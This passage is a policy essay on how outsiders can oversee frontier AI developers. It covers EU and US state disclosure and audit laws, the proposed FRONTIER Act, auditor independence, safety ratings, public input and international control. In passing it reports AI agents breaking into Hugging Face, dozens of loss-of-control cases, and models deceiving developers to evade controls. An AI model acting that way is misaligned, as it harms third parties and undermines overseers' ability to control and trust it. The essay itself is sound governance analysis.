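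These arguments support limiting who may receive a secret, but not keeping it inside the company, since an attorney general or a small team of vetted evaluators can hear a warning without publishing it. Employees also need to know the limits before they speak, and the three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with external safety organisations. Anthropic has partly done this for METR's embedded team, but it excludes model architecture, so an employee worried about an opaque design would still need the company's permission to explain it.

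## Laws that require disclosure and audits

METR and Apollo Research examine AI companies by invitation, so a company that dislikes their terms can decline. A law can require a company to publish documents, admit an auditor or stop using a model. The European Union and three American states have passed laws for frontier developers that mostly require disclosure. Only Illinois requires regular audits, which begin in 2028. A bill in Congress would go much further, but one of its two authors has not yet accepted the latest version.

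### What the European Union can demand

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The company must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

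The EU's code of practice explains in detail how to comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act, but has to show in some other way that it does.

Signatories must have independent outsiders evaluate their models, unless one of two exceptions applies. The first is that the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the full process. The second is that the signatory searched early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. In the second case, the signatory must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

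The first exception should rarely cover a company's most capable new model, which can usually do things its predecessors couldn't. The second is easier to abuse, because the number of willing evaluators depends on the terms the company offers. A company that allows only a week of access and insists on approving the report may get no suitable applicants.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and request access to the source code. It can also require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not appear to have announced a fine or a restriction on a model in its first four months with these powers.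 That isn't much evidence that enforcement is weak, since the Commission would normally ask for information first, and a company might comply in private.

### Three similar state laws and one audit

California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They must also publish a transparency report with each new model, including a summary of their risk assessments and how much outsiders were involved in them.

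New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, finds both very similar to California's law, except that Illinois requires audits. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance and assess its internal controls. This requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor needs expertise in the safety of frontier models and must have no financial conflict of interest. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds that a summary and a redacted report must become public within 30 days.

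California passed two further laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets out how independent verification organisations can assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, as CIO Dive reports. Neither law appears to require developers to hire a verification organisation or an auditor. The laws could still be useful if they help create a pool of competent auditors before another law requires audits.

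The table compares these laws with the federal bill as its authors introduced it in July 2026.

| Law | Who is covered | What is published | Who audits | Maximum penalty | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Models presumed to pose systemic risk, above 10²⁵ operations | Summary of training content; under the code, summaries of safety documents where needed | No regular audit; outside evaluators under the code, with exceptions; the Commission can evaluate models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
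| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties above $500 million in revenue | Framework and transparency reports | Nobody | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Verification organisations and AI auditors | Register of auditors | Sets rules for auditors but appears to require no audit | Unclear | Signed 9 September 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | Nobody | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
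| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, plus audit summary and redacted report | Independent third party, every year | Civil penalties, which the attorney general can seek | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers by revenue and spending | Framework, transparency reports and redacted audit reports | Yearly auditor; for the largest developers, also a licensed verifier | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | Not law; first audits a year after enactment |

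The fines differ greatly in size. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, California's $1 million fine equals about ten and a half minutes of revenue. The attorney general could allege many violations at once, but delaying a profitable model for a month would still cost a company far more than a single fine.

The laws also differ in how they define incidents and how quickly developers must report them. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Under California's SB 53, losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured, and nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether the break-in met that test.

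The federal bill omits the condition about injury, so any loss of control of a frontier model would require a report within 72 hours. Under this rule, the government would probably have heard about each of the more than 80 such cases at OpenAI as it happened, without a subpoena.

### What the FRONTIER Act would add

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire an auditor each year to test whether they had followed their own frameworks. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also need a federally licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards were good enough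 and to report at least every six months.

An IVO would have a legal right of access to a company's systems, staff and unredacted records. It would send its report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't soften the findings before officials saw them. The company would then have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would have another seven days to say whether it thought the fixes were adequate.

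The company could still redact trade secrets and other sensitive material from the public version, but the attorney general or a participating state could challenge a redaction as too broad. A Commerce Department official would then have 30 days to review the redaction. Anthropic faced no such review when it redacted METR's acceleration report.

Under the bill, the commerce secretary could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that discovered such a risk would have to refer it within 72 hours. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office states that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order.

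This would let outsiders stop a decision, but only in an emergency. The bill, like SB 53, counts only a single incident with many casualties or huge damage as catastrophic. A gradual loss of control over research, or a steady increase in its speed, might never count as imminent.

The standard for ordinary reviews is loose. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its expected catastrophic harm. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so on a simple calculation the model passes. Many people would reject a 1% chance of a disaster that large, especially if the benefits went mainly to others. The federal rules could make the test stricter, but as written, a verifier must estimate a model's value to society as well as its danger.

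MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes another bill, the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November. The National Security Agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to examine a model before its release. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could release the model if the agency missed its deadline. The bill would make government testing compulsory, except for models that a company keeps for itself.

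### Models that never leave the company

Most of these laws require a transparency report when a developer releases a model. If a developer trains a model, uses it for a year to design its successor and then deletes it, the public may never receive a report about it.

The EU's AI Act is probably the weakest law here. Its duty to assess systemic risk covers a model's development, but the Act applies mainly to models that a company places on the European market. Its preamble excludes a model used only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. A research model might fall outside that exclusion if the company's products depend on it, but the Commission would have to establish this before it could examine a model on servers in California.

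SB 53 covers internal use more directly. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they handle catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of that risk, normally every three months. The summaries are confidential, so outside researchers cannot see them. SB 53 does not give the officials who receive them the power to halt internal use.

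California's law requires a company's framework to include rules for internal use. If the framework includes them, auditors in Illinois should be able to check whether the company followed them. The FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring the IVO to assess risks from internal use and by allowing emergency orders to suspend that use.

Trahan is now revising that bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the revision would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, which it describes as AI systems helping to build new models with little human involvement. If the final text uses a similar definition, it could miss much of AI's current contribution to research, since AI has so far sped up Anthropic's research mainly as an assistant. A requirement to report the measured speed-up would cover that contribution,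 however much supervision the models had.

### What an auditor would do

Brundage and colleagues propose frontier AI audits that would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, the theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction, rather than catastrophic risk alone. The auditor would examine the whole organisation as well as individual models, because a model that passes its tests can still be dangerous if the company ignores its own rules.

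For example, a company's framework might require a named manager to approve any AI agent before it can change training code. An auditor checking this rule first needs a complete list of the agents that can change the code. The company can supply one, but the auditor should compare it with server logs, since any agent missing from the list would otherwise go uninspected.

The auditor then draws a random sample and checks whether each approval came before the agent started work. If 5% of the agents had no approval, the chance that a sample of 59 would contain none of them is

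0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%.

If an auditor samples 59 agents and finds that managers approved all of them, the auditor can be roughly 95% confident that fewer than one agent in 20 lacks approval. This doesn't show that the managers thought carefully before approving anything. To check that, the auditor would have to interview them, look for requests they had refused, and perhaps submit a dangerous request to see what happened.

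Brundage and colleagues call their four grades of audit AI Assurance Levels. In the example, an auditor at the lowest level might have to take the list of agents largely on trust during a short visit. Continuous verification at the highest level could rule out a hidden set of agents. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a starting point for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

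Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events. If nobody recorded why a manager approved an agent, an auditor who arrives ten months later will hear only the manager's current explanation. The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit section requires companies to keep the audit report, but doesn't specify which daily logs they must keep for the auditor to examine.

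An audit can become a box-ticking exercise if the company writes the standard, as can the reviews of Anthropic's compliance with its own safety policy. A developer whose framework requires two weeks of outside testing before internal use could cut the requirement to two days, publish a justification within 30 days as Illinois requires, and then pass its audit. To prevent this, a regulator would need to set a minimum standard, which the FRONTIER Act would require.

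Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, similarly objects that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). An IVO must recommend corrections and tell the government whether the company's response is adequate, which partly provides such tools. An Illinois audit that finds a serious weakness will still put pressure on the company, because customers and the attorney general can read the redacted report, but the law's audit clause may not force the company to fix the weakness.

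### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

Companies usually choose and pay their own financial auditors. The Illinois law and the federal bill keep this basic arrangement. The federal bill forbids the developer and its compliance auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it forbids fees that depend on the audit's result. But auditors may still expect a company to replace them if they report too many problems.

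Some of the best evidence on this problem comes from industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many plants to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator to test a different system over two years. The test covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes. The researchers left 240 plants under the old rules and moved 233 to the new system.

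In the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies then repeated some of the measurements without warning. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the old system was largely corrupt. Auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, whatever the true figure. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when 59% actually did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the worst polluters.

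Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new rules. This suggests that much of the dishonesty came from the old incentives rather than from a few bad firms. But the experiment changed the choice of auditor, the fee, the checks and, later, the bonus together, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

The Gujarat results apply only partly to AI. Anyone with the right equipment can remeasure the particles leaving a chimney, but two competent teams can disagree about whether a model is likely to deceive its developer. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many auditors to assign to them at random. With six developers and three qualified auditors, for example, random assignment would soon give a company the same auditor again, and an auditor hoping for other work from the company might still want to please it.

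Honest reports also mattered to plants because Gujarat's regulator could fine the worst polluters or close them down. AI developers would have less reason to improve after an honest audit if nobody could act on it.

Random rechecks look like the easiest part of the Gujarat system to copy. A second team could rerun the first auditor's tests on a saved copy of the model, or draw a new sample of approvals. Suppose a regulator rechecks 20% of audits, and a recheck exposes a dishonest audit 70% of the time. A dishonest auditor then has a 14% chance of exposure on each audit and a 53% chance over five, which is a serious business risk if exposure means losing a licence.

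The FRONTIER Act contains some of these incentives. The government could order a new assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, and would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. A verifier could keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company ignored, which would give verifiers a reason to report bad news.

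The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury. Without some protection, few firms would risk being sued over a billion-dollar disaster. But investors can sometimes sue financial auditors for negligence, which gives auditors a reason to be careful. The protection would remove that incentive for verifiers, so careful verification would depend more on the licence rules.

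### How Wirecard's auditor missed €1.9 billion

In June 2020 the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably didn't exist. The accounting firm EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade. The Financial Times reported that for several years EY had not asked a Singapore bank directly whether it held large sums Wirecard claimed to have there. EY had relied instead on documents from Wirecard and a trustee who supposedly looked after the money.

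Wirecard chose and paid EY, which resembles the Gujarat problem, but it also paid KPMG, a rival accounting firm that its supervisory board hired for a special investigation in October 2019. KPMG nevertheless reported six months later that it couldn't verify much of the company's reported business. EY then sought better evidence itself and refused to approve the next accounts.

KPMG had a narrow question to investigate, and journalists had already published detailed allegations. Its success suggests that a second auditor can help even when the company pays for the audit, provided the auditor has a clear task and knows where to look. It also shows the importance of getting evidence from someone other than the company.

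An AI auditor could check a developer's list of training runs by asking its cloud provider how much computing power the developer used each month. If the listed runs accounted for only 70% of it, the auditor would know to ask about the rest. This would work less well for a company such as Google, which owns its data centres, so the auditor might have to take readings directly from the machines.

### Cost, secrets and a shortage of auditors

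Nobody has a reliable estimate of what annual audits of frontier developers would cost. Bogen and her colleagues warn of "regulatory moats", rules that protect large companies because smaller ones can't afford to comply. Illinois exempts companies below its revenue threshold of $500 million. But if an audit cost $5 million, it would take about 1% of revenue from a company just above the threshold, and only 0.01% from one with revenue of $50 billion.

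The industry's best-known figure comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, which estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, so it offers little guidance on the cost of an audit.

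Developers have a stronger objection about security, because an auditor who visits several developers poses the same risk of leaks as an embedded evaluator. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could make compliance auditors read documents on its premises and restrict their notes. These precautions are sensible, but they could slow an audit so much that it becomes superficial. The bill handles this better for IVOs, whose reports must describe any important limit on what they could examine.

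The shortage of auditors may be harder to solve. Auditors need to understand frontier models well enough to challenge the people who build them, and many who can do this have worked for a developer or hope to. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. A strict rule on financial conflicts might also exclude Accenture from auditing Anthropic. METR's staff are already doing work at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

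The FRONTIER Act seems written to allow for a shortage of verifiers. The largest developers would not need one until a year after the government licensed the first verifier able to take on a client, and Congress's auditors would report annually on the number and independence of verifiers. This is realistic, but it could leave the companies without this review for a long time. In Illinois, the first audits are more than a year away. If the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will double about three times before then.

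### Whether Congress will override the states

Federal rules could replace the state laws or add to them, and a company that operates nationally would prefer one set of rules to fifty. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as laws the bill targets. States could keep their general laws, so an attorney general could still sue a developer for misleading the public.

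The federal bill would replace Illinois's yearly compliance audit with a system that would be stronger if the government enforced it. But a reluctant commerce secretary could license few verifiers and never issue an emergency order, and states could not make up for this by passing their own audit laws. The bill reduces this danger by letting state attorneys general sue to enforce many of its duties, though they could not license verifiers or suspend models.

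An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, had much broader pre-emption (federal law displacing state law) and would have restricted states for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its pre-emption made it harmful overall. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, objected that "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

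On 19 November Trahan proposed that federal law should set minimum requirements and let stricter state laws stay in force. This would protect the Illinois audits if Congress later weakened the federal ones. Courts would have to decide which laws are stricter, for example when a state requires more frequent audits but gives the auditor less access. Companies could also face several overlapping audits. States could avoid this by accepting a federal audit report and asking only for whatever it left out.

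Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then must start again. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, so Trahan will be in a stronger position to advance her version, but President Trump could still veto it.

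## Public ratings, public input and shared international control

Most of the people frontier AI will affect are not directors, evaluators or officials, and most of them live outside the United States. Some organisations have tried to involve them by publishing safety grades, asking the public how a model should behave, or proposing that states run or inspect AI development together. One of these efforts has changed a model that a company sold, but none has given outsiders the power to stop a model.

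### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades leading AI companies about twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine of them.

The institute's staff gather evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether outside experts test a model before release and how the company treats whistleblowers. They also send each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then grade each company from A+ to F in the domains they know well, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averages the experts' grades within each of six domains, then averages the six domain grades.

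| Company | Overall | Score (out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Governance and accountability | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C- | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | F | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | F | No |
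| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | No |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Every company did badly on it, as they had in the December 2025 edition, according to Fortune (2025).

### How far to trust the grades

The institute can't check what companies tell it, and it assumes that their official reports are true. A careful company that says little about its work could therefore score worse than a careless one that publishes a lot. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it didn't answer the survey, so some of its fall may reflect missing information. Answering the survey is also one of the 37 indicators, so it affects grades directly. Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement against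 developing superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe. The institute organised that statement, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with the institute's views on policy.

Mistral, the French developer in last place, told AFP that the framework doesn't suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral publishes models that anyone can download and modify. Its objection is reasonable for some indicators, such as the one on stopping users from training away a model's safeguards, which is very hard once they have their own copy. But a developer of open models can still write a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, and the institute found neither at Mistral.

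The choice of graders matters most when companies' scores are close. If all seven experts graded every domain, and one of them changed every grade for a company from A+ to F, the company's score would fall by 4.3/7, or about 0.61. That is more than the 0.38 gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, but far less than the 2.33 gap between Anthropic and Mistral. Not every expert graded every domain, so one person's influence could be somewhat larger. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

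The fall in OpenAI's overall grade from C+ to C is poor evidence that its conduct got worse. Its score was only 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and it would have kept that grade if one expert had marked it one step higher in about three of the six domains. (One line of the institute's text still gives it a C+.) The institute had also added an expert to the panel and two indicators on current harms since the previous edition. The grade doesn't reflect the Hugging Face break-in, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June.

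The survey can still reveal facts that a company hadn't volunteered. OpenAI disclosed that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". No other company explained how its outside testing related to internal deployment. This admission is more useful than OpenAI's letter grade to anyone worried about self-improvement.

Changes in conduct that the index caused are harder to find. At the time of an earlier edition, only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy, as Bug's *Ocjene sigurnosti umjetne inteligencije vodećih tvrtki*, a Croatian summary, reports. By summer 2026 Anthropic had published one too. The poor grades may have encouraged this, but California had also begun to require internal reporting channels in January. Over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped promises to pause development, as Axios' *AI companies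 retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports. The grades have no legal consequences, so they have an effect only if employees, customers or legislators act on them.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

The index shows readers a company's conduct only afterwards, but in 2023 Anthropic tried asking the public beforehand how a model should behave. It already trained Claude partly on a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge which of two responses is better. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology, it asked about 1,000 American adults to write a different one. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the results.

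Participants used Polis, a website where people agree with, disagree with or pass on short statements, and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 34 votes per statement. If 34 randomly chosen people split evenly on a statement, its support in the whole group could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. Polis doesn't spread votes evenly, so some results were more precise than this and others less.

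The software also sorted participants into two groups that tended to vote alike, and the researchers favoured statements with support in both. Leaving aside a small correction for statements with few votes, the score they used is

consensus score = (share agreeing in group A) × (share agreeing in group B).

A statement supported by 80% of each group scores 0.64. One supported by everyone in group A and 40% of group B scores 0.40, even if 70% of all participants support it. This rule protects the smaller group from being outvoted, but it excludes the questions people disagree on most. For example, participants split over whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty, so the public constitution didn't settle that question.

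About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on balanced, objective information and on accessibility. It also more often described good behaviour to aim for than bad behaviour to avoid.

The researchers then trained one small model on each constitution. The two models did equally well at language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias across nine social categories, such as age and disability. On contentious subjects, it tended to reframe the question in positive terms, while the other model might refuse to answer. The public's principles were therefore good enough to train a usable model.

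### From a public vote to Claude 3

One of the public's statements was that AI should be understanding, accessible and flexible towards people with disabilities. Both groups broadly supported it. The researchers rewrote it as an instruction for choosing between two responses and included it in the public constitution. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on disability rights to Claude's own constitution, and credited this research.

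A proposal from the public therefore reached a commercial product, but Anthropic made the final choice and could have ignored the vote. In January 2026 it replaced the list of principles with a much longer document written by its own staff, who consulted outside experts but did not hold a comparable public vote.

OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025, called collective alignment. More than 1,000 people around the world ranked possible responses to difficult prompts, and OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the specification for its models. It turned the disagreements into proposed amendments and adopted some of them. The participants were only advisers, and OpenAI rejected a proposal to allow political content tailored to particular audiences even though they were fairly comfortable with it. OpenAI was concerned about the danger of personalised persuasion on a large scale.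 That may well have been the right decision, since each participant was judging single responses, not the effect of millions of them.

Anthropic has since consulted far more people. In December 2025 it had Claude interview about 81,000 people in 159 countries about their hopes and fears for AI. However, all of them already used Claude, and they had no proposal to vote on.

All three exercises concerned how a chatbot should talk to people or what its users want from it. None let the public decide, for example, whether a company should automate its research or how much outside testing a model needs before staff use it internally. Those questions are harder to explain to a random sample of adults, but a smaller citizens' panel could hear from experts on both sides over several weekends, as Irish citizens' assemblies have done on constitutional questions. A company could bind itself to such a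 panel by promising beforehand to adopt its decision, or to let an outside body rule on any refusal.

### An inspectorate for AI

A public vote at Anthropic, however well run, would not bind a developer in Beijing. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested that superintelligence would eventually need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. This body would inspect any AI project above a certain size, require audits and restrict how developers use their systems.

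States declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, and its inspectors check the declarations. A board of 35 countries decides most questions by majority and can report a violation to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. The main nuclear treaty also doesn't require the five states it recognises as nuclear powers to accept full inspections. An AI inspectorate with the same rules would have the least authority over the two countries with the leading developers.

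*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), co-written by Robert Trager, now one of the index's graders, proposed certifying countries instead of companies. Each state would regulate its own developers, and an international body would check whether the state's rules and enforcement met a common standard. Members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could deny those countries advanced chips. The scheme spares companies from foreign inspectors, who might steal their secrets, but it depends on governments being strict with their own most valuable companies.

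MIRI, whose researchers once planned to build a superhuman AI, now wants states to halt such attempts. Its 2025 draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law, and would put all but very small clusters of advanced chips under monitoring. Chips can be counted, so these rules are easier to inspect than a rule about what a model can do. But researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power, so the inspectors would have to lower the limit over time or also restrict research, which MIRI proposes. Restricting research is much harder to verify and much more intrusive than limiting computing power.

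### Who would control a joint project

Some people would go further and have states build advanced AI together. The 2023 proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would have a single international laboratory do all the most advanced work. Member states would ban such work everywhere else, which is meant to end the race between developers.

Control would depend on the voting rules. Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought suggest learning from Intelsat, which the United States and its partners set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. Members' votes were based on how much they invested, and the American member began with about 61%. Important decisions needed the largest member's share plus another 12.5 percentage points, or 73.5%. The Americans could therefore block any decision but could not make important ones alone. A later agreement capped each member's share of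 the votes at 40%.

A joint AI project would need to decide separately how many votes it takes to start something and how many to stop it. Suppose the United States has 40% of the votes, China has 30% and everyone else has 30%, and a new training run needs two-thirds. The United States could block a run alone, while China would need support from members with a little over 3% of the votes. If stopping a run also took two-thirds, the United States could keep a dangerous one going even if every other member voted to stop it.

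Votes also give members little control if the host country can send soldiers to seize the data centre. Members could encrypt the finished model and divide the key among five countries, so that running it requires the parts held by any four. The host couldn't then use the model alone, and any two countries could block its use by withholding their parts. But the host would still have the chips and many of the researchers, and might be able to train another model.

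The main objection is that an exclusive project would create the concentration of power it is meant to prevent, because whoever took control of it would have no rival with comparable technology. Supporters can reply that dozens of governments inside the project would watch one another, whereas a company's board answers to far fewer people. That reply is reasonable while the members disagree, but weaker if two or three of them control most of the votes and decide to share the benefits among themselves.

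An inspectorate is less exposed to this objection because it doesn't own a powerful model. It could still concentrate power indirectly if it shut down everyone except one favoured country. The inspectorate looks like the safer of the two to try first, although it would give poorer countries little say in what the technology is for.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China are nowhere near either arrangement. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports. Officials held a first round of talks in September, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). Later that month, the two leaders agreed to continue the talks and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

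The United States and China haven't fully agreed on a name for their AI dialogue. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", and China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out a more serious gap, which is that the announcement gave no starting date for the communication channel and didn't define which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other.

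Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, expects one trigger for using the planned US-China incident channel to be an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. He told VOA, in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that each government would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents.

The Hugging Face break-in illustrates his point. OpenAI took nine days to link the attack to its own agents. Suppose the target had been a Chinese hospital, California's law had covered the incident, and OpenAI had taken the full 15 days the law allows for a report. California officials would have learned of the attack 24 days after it began. They would then have had to tell the federal government before it could tell China. OpenAI actually went public a day after finding the link, but a hotline shouldn't depend on a company's willingness to do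 that. Unless companies have to report to the federal government faster, American officials might have no information to give when China calls.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the next round would cover setting up the direct alert channel and sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing methods are a sensible place to start, since each side can check the other's results on its own models without revealing how it trains them. Some tests would still be sensitive, because a good test of hacking skill can also help a developer train a model to hack better.

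Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. This would extend Xi's 2024 agreement with Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. However, no written statement from the talks mentions the new agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

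Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR story, found no details of what the guardrails would contain or when negotiations would begin. Neither government appears to have confirmed that the dialogue's November round took place. The US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips three days before the leaders met. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

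So far the dialogue can inform the two governments, but it doesn't bind them or give anyone the right to inspect a laboratory. It could still be very useful. If an American company's AI agents accidentally attacked a Chinese power station, a prompt and believable explanation through the dialogue could stop China from treating the attack as deliberate.

### Whom the public trusts

Surveys suggest that Americans want oversight of AI but have little confidence in companies or the government to provide it. In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 US adults how much confidence they had in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and in the US government to regulate its use effectively. About 59% had little or no confidence in the companies, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government. The difference is too small to show that people would rather leave oversight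 to companies.

In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked 3,128 US adults who should carry out safety tests and evaluations of AI. Of these, 72% chose independent experts, more than chose the government or the companies. Because the question was about who should do the testing, and respondents could choose more than one answer, it doesn't measure trust in the same way as Pew's.

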